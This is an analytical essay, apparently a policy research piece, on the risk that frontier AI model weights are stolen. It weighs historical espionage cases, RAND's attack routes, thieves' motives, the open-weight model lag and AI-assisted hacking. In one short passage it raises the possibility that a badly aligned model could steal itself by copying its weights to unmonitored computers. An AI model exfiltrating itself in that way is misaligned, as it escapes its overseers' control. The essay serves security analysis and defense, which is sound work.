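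It is still unclear how the NSA lost the tools. In September 2016 the official investigation was focusing on a theory that an operative had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them, according to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016). Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017), citing The New York Times, reports that after 15 months investigators still did not know whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both, and that the agency feared a leaker might still be at work. The Shadow Brokers also publicly identified Jake Williams as a former NSA hacker, a job he had never disclosed, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. This suggests they knew things about the agency that they would not have learned from the tools alone.

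The NSA had also lost control of some tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, was using NSA tools in March 2016. Symantec's *Buckeye* notes that the group's versions differed from those the Shadow Brokers later published, so it may have got them another way. CERT-EU (2019), the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, considered the source unknown. According to Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian*, the leading assumption is that Buckeye captured one of the tools from network traffic when the NSA used it, then rebuilt it. That would resemble distillation more than weight theft, because Buckeye would have worked from what the NSA sent out, without needing to enter the agency's systems. But Check Point Research also found strong evidence that a second Chinese group, APT31, had the NSA's actual files for a different tool.

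The public didn't learn of Buckeye's tools until three years after the group began using them, when a security company reported finding them in attacks. A spy service running a stolen model might leave no such traces for outsiders to find.

These cases are less similar to model theft in how the theft happens. The Shadow Brokers' first release was only 234 megabytes, according to Popular Science's *Who Hacked The NSA?* (2016), and a model of just one terabyte would be more than 4,000 times as large. Size does not rule out theft, especially by an insider with years to spare. After the NSA contractor Harold Martin was arrested in 2016, prosecutors said that agents had seized devices holding about 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was necessarily secret. But he had been taking material home for about 20 years, far longer than a frontier model would stay up to date.

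Hacking tools also have to be used on other people's computers, where an operative can leave one behind or a target can record the attack. A developer can sell a model's answers without sending the weights anywhere, though it may choose to place copies with cloud companies or customers. The NSA case is therefore weaker evidence of how likely thieves are to get a frontier model's weights. It is still good evidence of what can happen when a ready-to-use digital capability gets out, and of how hard it can be to find out how it got out.

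### RAND's 38 routes

RAND's 2024 study did not rely on finding a whole theft that resembled the one it feared. The team broke the problem into 38 ways of attacking weights, or of getting closer to them, and looked for real examples of each. It sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising login credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system
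- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks
- unauthorized physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The researchers collected candidate routes from published work and expert interviews, then searched for evidence that each had been used successfully against a real digital system. They also included a route if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts told them of cases that were not public. The vast majority of the 38 routes have real-world precedents.

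Thieves have already bribed employees, compromised suppliers and stolen credentials, and an attack on an AI company could combine those methods. This record helps a company decide what to defend against, because it shows that few of the routes to stealing a model are speculative. It also weakens a simple version of the no-precedent argument, that stealing frontier weights would require something nobody has done before.

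However, completing every step is harder than completing any one of them, because the theft fails if a single essential step fails. If a theft requires five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, it succeeds about 33 percent of the time. If each step has a 50 percent chance, that falls to about 3 percent. So even when every step has a convincing precedent, the whole theft may still be very unlikely to succeed.

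An attacker may be able to try many times. If each of ten independent attempts has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 26 percent. RAND makes the same point about repeated attempts, and adds that there can be several separate routes to the weights, so strong defenses on one do not make up for weak defenses on another. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because a company that catches one intruder may fix the weakness that the next one needed.

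The last step, getting terabytes out of a well-monitored company quickly and unnoticed, has the least precedent. The nearest example in RAND's list is an accident. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data to outsiders, including backups of employees' computers, through a link that gave access to far more than the company intended. There is no public evidence that a thief copied all of it.

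RAND also asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker. Eight routes scored as probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores estimate whether one operation could use a route to get closer to the weights, not whether it could finish the theft or how often such attacks happen. The experts had to assume a victim with only basic (SL1) defenses, except where a route targeted a particular defense, so a leading developer with better security should be harder to attack than the scores imply.

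The scoring also leaned slightly toward rating routes as feasible. If an expert called a route infeasible for some grade of attacker but the record showed such attackers using it, the team sensibly disregarded the expert's view. The record can rarely correct an expert who wrongly calls a route feasible, because failed attacks seldom become public and would not prove the route infeasible. On the other hand, RAND's list may omit routes that only the most capable states know.

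### What a list of thefts leaves out

The six cases are famous because thieves succeeded and somebody found out. The list omits failed thefts, which makes theft look more common than it is, and undiscovered ones, which makes it look rarer. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so we can't tell whether the list overstates or understates how common theft is.

Accounts of famous cases also tend to exaggerate. RAND writes that Lapsus$ gained access to 366 companies by breaching Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, but 366 was Okta's early figure for customers who might have been affected. After investigating, Okta concluded that the intruders had reached the accounts of two customers.

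The list leaves out secrets such as the internet's DNSSEC root key. The domain name system translates names, such as website names, into the numerical addresses computers use, and DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. These signatures form a chain, with the root key at the top. A thief who had the key and could also interfere with internet traffic might forge answers for practically any name that DNSSEC protects. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has overseen the key since 2010, and nobody is known to have stolen it.

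ICANN's methods are unusually strict. The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites in the United States. Staff normally use it only about four times a year, in recorded ceremonies that several people from different organizations must attend. This suggests that a small group can keep a valuable digital secret for many years, at least from any attackers who have tried to steal it.

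Weights are much harder to protect this way. ICANN's key is tiny and can be used without leaving its device, while a popular model must run on thousands of chips all day. RAND recommends developing devices that would protect models the way ICANN's protect keys. A developer could follow ICANN's methods more closely with a finished but unreleased model than with one that serves millions of customers.

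Weak demand may also help explain why there is no known theft of the key. Forged signatures might alert the victims, ICANN can replace the key, and a government that wants to spy on someone usually has easier methods. Nobody outside the spy services knows whether anyone has seriously tried to steal it.

Other signing systems have a worse record than DNSSEC. In 2011, intruders used two companies that vouch for websites' identities, Comodo and DigiNotar, to issue false certificates. The DigiNotar attack exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. In 2023, according to RAND, hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to get into email accounts at dozens of organizations. Microsoft has one of the largest security teams in the world, but it never found out how they got the key. Listing only successes such as DNSSEC would therefore be as misleading as listing only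 famous thefts.

### What rate can anyone state?

Calculating how often secrets are stolen requires knowing how many secrets or owners thieves could have targeted. Few datasets include that number, and those that do don't measure how often thieves take an organization's most valuable secret. RAND cites a survey in which one in five organizations had accounts compromised through targeted deception in 2021. In the British government's 2025 survey, 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, but most of these were phishing attempts, fraudulent messages that may not have fooled anyone.

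RAND also draws on a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches. About 11 percent involved accidental disclosure, and almost 12 percent involved some physical element. These percentages describe how breaches happened, but estimating how likely a breach is would require knowing how many organizations had none.

Collections of ready-made hacking tools are the secrets most like model weights, but their theft rate also can't be calculated, because nobody has a full list of the agencies and companies that own them and most owners would not announce a loss. Besides the NSA and FireEye, the CIA lost information about its tools in a leak published in 2017, and the Italian spyware company Hacking Team lost its code in 2015. Four losses in about five years is striking for such a small field.

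A rough rate is possible for source code if the owners are chosen for their size instead of their misfortunes. Take Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft from 2010 through 2025, which gives 80 company-years. Starting in 2010 leaves out the theft from Google that made Operation Aurora famous, so that the count does not begin with a known case. At least four thefts in that period are well documented:

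- Apple, where code used to start iPhones appeared online in 2018, reportedly after an employee took it
- Microsoft, from which the SolarWinds intruders downloaded code
- Amazon, whose streaming service Twitch lost source code to an intruder in 2021
- Microsoft again, when Lapsus$ took code in 2022

Four known thefts in 80 company-years is a rate of 0.05 per company-year, or one every 20 years for each company. Including two borderline cases would raise the rate to 0.075. One is Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google, and the other is an intrusion at Microsoft, disclosed in 2024, in which Russian hackers reached source code but may not have copied it. With only four events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.13 because of chance alone. The count is also a minimum, since a thorough search might find other thefts.

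This rate can be compared with the AI companies' clean record because both count only thefts that became public. At 0.05 known thefts per company-year, five leading developers would have a roughly even chance of going three years without a known theft among them. So their clean record is about what one would expect even if they guard weights no better than large technology companies guard code.

The comparison is imperfect because frontier weights are harder to steal than typical source code, for two reasons. Far more people need copies of source code than need copies of weights. Most of these thieves also got only part of the owner's code, which can still be useful, while part of a model's weights would probably not work as a smaller model. But a complete set of weights is worth far more to a thief than a few folders of software, so more capable attackers may try harder to get it.

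The evidence suggests that large, well-defended technology companies have each lost some valuable code about once every two decades, counting only publicly known cases. It does not show that thieves eventually take practically everything of comparable value. Nobody yet knows whether model weights are safer than this code.

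## Did thieves of weapons and industrial technology get what they wanted?

A count of thefts leaves out how much the thieves gained. For some stolen weapons and industrial technology, historians and economists have tried to estimate how much time or money the theft saved. The gain depended less on how much the thieves took than on how much they still had to build themselves.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

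Klaus Fuchs was a physicist on the British team that joined the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. While working at Los Alamos, he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on less detailed information that supported Fuchs's description. On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with almost the same design as the one the United States had tested four years earlier.

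Nobody seriously disputes the Soviet copying, but estimates of the time it saved differ. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the saving at 18 months or more. A later US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, gives at least 12 to 18 months. Two historians quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* disagree more. David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether the spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously.

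| Estimate | Time saved | First Soviet test without spying |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | Early 1951 or later |
| OSTI | At least 12 to 18 months | Late 1950 or later |
| Holloway | About two to three years | 1951 or 1952 |
| Gordin | Possibly none | Possibly still 1949, but less certain |

Stalin made the bomb his top priority in August 1945, and the test came after four years of a crash program. If Holloway is right, the program would have taken six or seven years without the spies, so they shortened it by between a third and just over two-fifths. If they saved only 12 to 18 months, they shortened it by between a fifth and just over a quarter. These estimates are informed guesses, since nobody can know how long the program would have taken without Fuchs.

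The spies did not save more time because a bomb needs much more than a design. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get their uranium. By 1951, the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had first promised a bomb by 1947, but problems with plutonium production alone closed a reactor for a year.

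The congressional committee believed that Fuchs had also spared the Soviets many costly mistakes in enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Americans had built three plants, each using a different process, and Fuchs knew the one that proved far superior. Yet knowing which process to use did not quickly give the Soviets a working plant. According to Holloway, they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

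These difficulties also cast doubt on the boldest claim about the spies. A speaker in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* says that the Soviets needed only "a fraction" of the American cost, time and manpower. Even without the miners and prospectors, Holloway's figures put about 300,000 people in the Soviet project, more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of roughly 130,000. The comparison is rough, because by 1951 the Soviet Union was building up an arsenal.

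Gordin concedes that the spies saved the Soviets a lot of uncertainty. Fuchs warned them, for example, that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can ruin a bomb by setting it off too early. The Soviets could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. But stolen information also raised doubts. When a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap, and the government did nothing with it for about a year.

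A year or two could still matter a great deal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that Stalin refused in 1948 to support a North Korean invasion of the South but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening.

### The Tu-4 bomber

The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber without needing spies. Several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after missions against Japan, and the Soviet government kept them. Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane, and Tupolev's engineers took one apart to measure its components.

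The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949, five years after the original. The Soviet Union built 847 of them. Even with a finished aircraft to study, the engineers needed about two years to fly a copy, roughly as long as Boeing had taken from proposal to first flight. They had to adapt a plane designed in inches to materials made in metric sizes. The work would have taken longer if they had not been able to use a Soviet engine whose development had begun in the 1930s.

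Stalin got what he wanted, a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb much farther than his existing planes could. But the copy did not make the Soviet Union equal to the United States in aircraft design. By the time the Tu-4 entered service, the Americans were already flying a prototype jet bomber, the B-47.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

A single famous case can't show what spying is usually worth. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses records of the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. It compares the flow of information about each industry with changes in the gap between East and West Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

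Industries that received more stolen information narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, reports in its summary of a 2017 draft of the study that West German productivity was 3.6 times East German productivity. These figures imply that spying raised East Germany from about 24 percent of the West German level to about 28 percent. That is a large gain from one government program, but it left East Germany far behind.

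The spying was also cheap. According to the draft, a program that cost €11 million created more than €5 billion in value, and spying raised productivity in electronics by 41 percent. These figures are less secure than the published result, because the draft's main estimate was 10.3 percent and the published one was 13.3. Studies of this kind must also account for the possibility that spies concentrated on industries where the government was already investing heavily, which would make the spying look more useful than it was.

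Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. Factories that were far behind often lacked the machines or skills to use a stolen improvement.

### Why stolen plans did not produce an F-22

Advanced weapons are even harder for a thief to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to match a rival's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany tried to match the *Dreadnought*, a British battleship that had made all earlier ones obsolete. A century later, China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

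Germany had little access to British technology and ignored some of the intelligence it received, but it caught up in three to five years. It could use its existing industries, such as the steelmaker Krupp, which already made excellent armor. China had far more help. Its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. It also hired Western aerospace engineers and obtained an American stealth plane that had crashed in Serbia. Yet its J-20 fighter entered service only in 2017, about 20 years after the project began, which is roughly how long the F-22 took. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22.

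The copy wasn't especially cheap either. The article puts the cost of each J-20 at $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. It describes the saving as 14 to 20 percent, but its own figures give 16 to 30 percent. Engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion developing them between 2010 and 2015, and still had to use older Chinese engines or Russian ones.

Gilli and Gilli give two reasons why stolen plans are hard to use. The first is absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories and trained people a country needs before it can use someone else's knowledge. The Soviet Union, for instance, learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

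The second reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how experienced people have that isn't in the plans or files a thief can take. An engineer may recognize that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Thousands of engineers work on a modern fighter jet, and each holds a small piece of this knowledge, so a spy or defector can supply only a fraction of it.

Even the owner can lose such knowledge. In the 1990s, the United States began refurbishing nuclear warheads and found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which it had produced in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the records were poor. Making it again took about ten years and tens of millions of dollars.

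The comparison rests on only two cases, a century apart, and it can't show how long China would have needed without the stolen plans. If China would have needed 30 years, the theft saved a decade. The article's verdict on the J-20 is also out of date, since China has now built the plane in large numbers and fitted it with Chinese engines. The evidence better supports the claim that stolen plans don't let a country skip the work than the claim that they save little time.

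In a shorter Washington Post article, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, Gilli and Gilli add that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there", with only one or a few problems left to solve. Glitz and Meyersson found much the same in East German industry, using a very different method. Gilli and Gilli also mention reports that China stole more than 50 terabytes of military data over 15 years. If those reports are right, thieves have already moved more data than many frontier models' weights contain, though far more slowly than a model thief would want.

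### Chipmakers and their former employees

A company can get tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it. In February 2025, a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker founded in 2016. In a related case later that year, South Korean prosecutors alleged that another former Samsung employee had copied hundreds of production steps by hand and that CXMT had adapted the process to its own equipment.

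According to the prosecutors, CXMT began making that generation of chips in 2023, the first Chinese company to do so. Samsung had begun in 2016. If the allegations are true, CXMT had the instructions for making the chips, some of the people who had worked on them and strong government support, and still started about seven years after Samsung. But a new company on its own might have taken much longer or never succeeded.

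Documents alone may be worth less. Another South Korean court sentenced to prison a former employee of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix who had printed thousands of pages of company documents before moving to Huawei. It is not publicly known how much Huawei gained from them, if anything.

In 2009, a California jury found that SMIC, a Chinese company that makes chips for other firms, had misused trade secrets from its Taiwanese rival TSMC. SMIC agreed to pay $200 million and give TSMC a stake in the company. In 2023, SMIC was still about five years behind, making chips roughly comparable to those TSMC had introduced in 2018. By then, export controls were keeping SMIC from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

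### The turbine software that worked at once

The American company AMSC made control systems for wind turbines. Its largest customer, the Chinese turbine manufacturer Sinovel, had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services. In 2011, Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who secretly copied the control software's source code and adapted it for Sinovel. Sinovel could then run its turbines without buying the software from AMSC, and it stopped accepting AMSC's shipments.

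AMSC discovered the theft within months, when its employees found a turbine in China running software that the company had not released. The discovery came too late to keep the company from losing more than $1 billion in stock market value and cutting almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce.

An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic in 2011. In January 2018, a federal jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets. The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss.

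Sinovel gained so much so quickly because it already had everything else it needed to use the stolen software. Its turbines contained the hardware that the software was written for, and Karabasevic knew how to make the adjustments. Sinovel could use the software without being able to design a better version, much as attackers could use the NSA's leaked hacking tools without the agency's skill at building them.

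### Using a stolen model and building the next one

A thief who wants to use a frontier model is more like Sinovel than like a country with the plans for a jet engine, because the weights are a finished product and the thief needs no factory. Beria could not tell whether his spies' reports were genuine, but someone who stole a model could find out whether it worked by running it for a few hours.

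The weights alone would give a thief a very good model, but they are less useful for building the next one. They do not include the training data, the records of failed experiments or the researchers' sense of what to try next. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls this sense "research taste" and argues that spies can't easily transfer it, because people acquire it mainly by working with more experienced researchers.

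The thief could still learn from the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A frontier model can also write code, plan experiments and analyze results, so unlike a captured B-29, it could help with the research for its own successor. A developer just behind the frontier would benefit most, since it would have the chips, data and staff to use that help. For the same reason, East Germany's stronger industries gained more from spying than its weaker ones.

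The comparison with turbine software may make running a stolen model sound too easy. Sinovel had an insider who knew the code, whereas someone who steals a model might have only a file of numbers. A participant in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* guesses that getting an unfamiliar model to work from its weights alone could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the design was. The same participant recalls that Google's open-weight model Gemma took a fair amount of work to run properly, even though Google had published a description and some faulty code.

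The known leaks do not show whether thieves could run a stolen frontier model whose design was secret. Hobbyists soon ran both LLaMA and miqu, but Meta had published LLaMA's design, and miqu was built on Llama 2, whose design was also public. Nobody has publicly tried to run a stolen frontier model with a secret design.

But the objection is probably weaker than it looks. Other participants in the discussion point out that the file itself would reveal a lot about the design, and that a thief who could reach the weights could very likely take at least some of the code too. The developer's servers need that code to run the model, so intruders might find it near the weights.

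The skills needed to run a stolen model are also much more common than those needed to build jet engines, which only a handful of companies can do. Thousands of engineers around the world run large open-weight models for a living, and the software they use is mostly public. A government or a large technology company could assign a team of them to a stolen model. A small criminal group would find it harder, though it might hire someone or rent computers.

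Hardware is a more serious limit, but mainly for a government that wants to use the model across its economy. A chip shortage could make theft less attractive to such a government, which might also lack the tacit knowledge needed to keep a large service fast and reliable.

The history of stolen weapons and industrial technology is therefore a good reason to doubt that one theft of weights would give a rival a lasting lead in AI. The stolen model would soon be out of date, and the rival would still need most of what it takes to build a better one. But this history is much less reassuring about what a thief could do with the model in the meantime.

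## Why might nobody have stolen one yet, and do those reasons still hold?

If no one has stolen a frontier model's weights, even in secret, thieves may have stayed away because the weights would add little to what they could already get, because the file was too hard to copy, because they lacked the chips to run it, or because they feared the response. Any forecast of future theft depends on which of these reasons applies. If a shortage of chips has kept thieves away, for example, developers' defenses have done little to prevent theft, and thefts could begin once thieves have more chips.

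### What a thief would want the weights for

In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee reviews the possible motives for theft and finds several weak. One is selling public access to the stolen model. A state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it has fewer chips and no comparable economies of scale. It might do better with a strong unreleased model, but Banerjee expects the developer would then release its own best model and win the customers back.

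Learning how to build models is another weak motive for theft. Banerjee thinks the weights would reveal the model's architecture and not much else. The exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could ask it about them.

A reader fairly objected that these two points are reasons not to steal a model. The reader also doubted the exception, because current models don't know the methods used to train them. The reader thought a thief would learn more from the file itself, which might reveal the design and perhaps some of the training data. The reader is probably right about models on general sale, but a model that a developer has adapted for its own researchers is more likely to have seen internal material. But Banerjee also points out that a thief who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the developer's methods already.

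Misuse is a stronger motive because it needs no customers. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief could also sell the weights to another government, which Banerjee thinks might pay more than $100 million. But free models only months behind would lower the price, and Banerjee assumes only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. Some of those countries have spy services that could attempt the theft themselves.

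Activists might publish the weights on principle, though Banerjee doubts that they have the skill to get them. A badly aligned model might also steal itself by copying its weights to computers that nobody monitored. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that an AI can be the intruder in a developer's systems, although they did not take weights.

Andrew Lohn (2026) described a motive missing from Banerjee's list, which is to find out what a rival has. Lohn testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China's reasons for stealing AI had been limited "until recently," but that this was changing, partly because the leading models were beginning to give their users an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that AI companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered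 software flaws. A spy might break in to steal those rather than the weights.

### Free models are a few months behind

The best open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI uses a different index, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 separate tests.

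| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average for the most capable open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
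| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests probably better show how far behind open-weight models are on unfamiliar work. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag will grow each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

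For general use, a thief's advantage over people with free models lasts only until those models catch up with the stolen one. If free models lag by four months and the stolen model has been on sale for three, the thief has about a month left, and would spend some of that getting the model to run. The thief could instead have paid for ordinary access to the model, or distilled it. Compared with a subscription, the weights of a released model mainly offer secrecy and freedom from the developer's safeguards.

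A long operation does not use up this advantage. Intruders who need a year to reach the weights can take whichever model is newest at the end of that year, and that model starts to lose value only when the developer finishes it.

How much the lag matters also depends on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a comparison OpenAI made in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's closed frontier models on a test of practical biology know-how that could help someone make a weapon. Stealing the closed model would have added little for that purpose.

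In hacking, the gap seems to be larger. A US and UK government analysis, described by Tech Policy Press, rated recent top Chinese models significantly behind the top American ones in offensive cyber ability. It also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks. So a criminal who only wants a model that will help with attacks can get one for free, but a spy service that wants the best hacking model still has a reason to steal one.

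Nobody is known to have stolen GPT-4, even though it was still ahead of the leaked miqu model ten months after GPT-4 came out. That lead was longer than most current estimates of the lag, so low added value probably isn't the whole explanation for the lack of thefts. Most likely, even the best models could do so little for spies and criminals at the time that a long lead was worth little to them. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If so, a four-month lead is worth more now than a ten-month lead was in 2023.

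### Models that nobody can buy

Those estimates compare free models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Stealing an unreleased model would therefore give a thief a larger lead over the free models, and a capability that no subscription could provide. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that theft of such internal models is the real risk to American interests.

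The best evidence on what these models are worth to their owners comes from METR, an independent evaluator. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and concluded that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

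*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analyzed, and the figure falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

When progress runs at double the old rate, a four-month lag covers as much progress as an eight-month lag did before. The finding also allows a rough estimate of what a stolen model would be worth to a rival developer. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it raises the pace of progress to about 1.8 times the old one. A rival who got the same benefit for four months would make as much progress as 7.2 months brought at the old pace. If free models would have raised the rival's pace to 1.5 times the old one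 anyway, which is only a guess, the rival would have made six months of progress without the theft. The theft would then gain the rival about five weeks of progress at the old pace.

Five weeks is a small gain for a major intelligence operation, but the gain grows quickly as the model becomes more useful. Banerjee imagines a future internal model that makes research five times as fast. Four months with that model would produce 20 months of progress, and the theft would gain the rival 14 months. Both gains are upper estimates for most thieves, because they assume that the rival has as many chips as Anthropic and engineers who can use the model equally well.

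METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers." This suggests that Anthropic thinks its research know-how is valuable to rivals even without the weights. Some of the redacted passages might be worth more than an older model to a thief who wants to build models, and they would be far easier to copy.

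In 2023, the low value of the weights was probably enough to explain why nobody stole them. Low value is still a good reason not to steal a model that anyone can rent, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore a restricted or internal one. Thieves who reason this way would probably now focus on models such as Mythos, which outsiders managed to use in April.

### Getting the file out

If difficulty explains why no frontier model is known to have been stolen, there should have been failed attempts, and successful thefts of other models should have happened at poorly protected companies. The known cases, at NovelAI and perhaps Fireworks AI, fit the second prediction.

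The evidence of failed attempts is indirect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts in AI and security, who consistently said that states were actively targeting American AI capabilities. If they are right, a lack of interest can't be the explanation. But "AI capabilities" covers much more than weights, and, as the paper discloses, three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers.

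The size of the file is the most distinctive obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA model that leaked in 2023. At one or two bytes per weight, the file would be 2.8 to 5.6 terabytes. The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but they are probably at least comparable.

A model's size helps the defender by making theft slower. If a company has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing that someone is copying its weights, a copy that takes ten days has a 60 percent chance of going unnoticed, and one that takes 60 days has a 5 percent chance. RAND's limits on outgoing data rely on this effect. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that size protects weights less than people have assumed.

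Difficulty is a better explanation for why criminals haven't stolen a model than for why the leading spy services haven't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers. Some developers have strengthened their defenses, but outsiders can't tell whether those defenses have kept up with the attackers.

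### What AI has done to the cost of an attack

In September 2026, David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organizations can't yet rely on automated defenses. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing a record number of security fixes, but that nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

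Two months later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than a person, and it costs little to run. Attackers can now find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

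Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. That is the entire budget of an OC1 operation, RAND's amateur grade. An attacker can now use AI to replace some skill with a small amount of money.

This does not yet give attackers a way into a leading developer's most protected systems. The NCSC said that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and that the tools are noisy and easy to detect. A company with strong basic defenses should stop most such attacks, but its suppliers and contractors may not. The agency also warned that future tools could be harder to detect.

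AI has therefore made the difficulty of theft a weaker explanation, mainly for less capable attackers and less careful companies. It has changed attackers' goals less. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make their work faster, larger in scale and more efficient. Model weights are an important exception, because hackers have more reason to steal a model as models get better at hacking.

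Most of the period without a known theft came before the rise in AI-assisted attacks. In December the agency published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says the progress of frontier models is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations."

### Running the model

A thief needs chips to run the model as well as the file itself. A model with several trillion weights would probably need a few dozen of the best AI chips just to answer one user at reasonable speed. A government or a large company can easily obtain that many, and a well-funded criminal group could rent them. How many more the thief needs depends on what they want to do with the model. The estimates in this table are rough.

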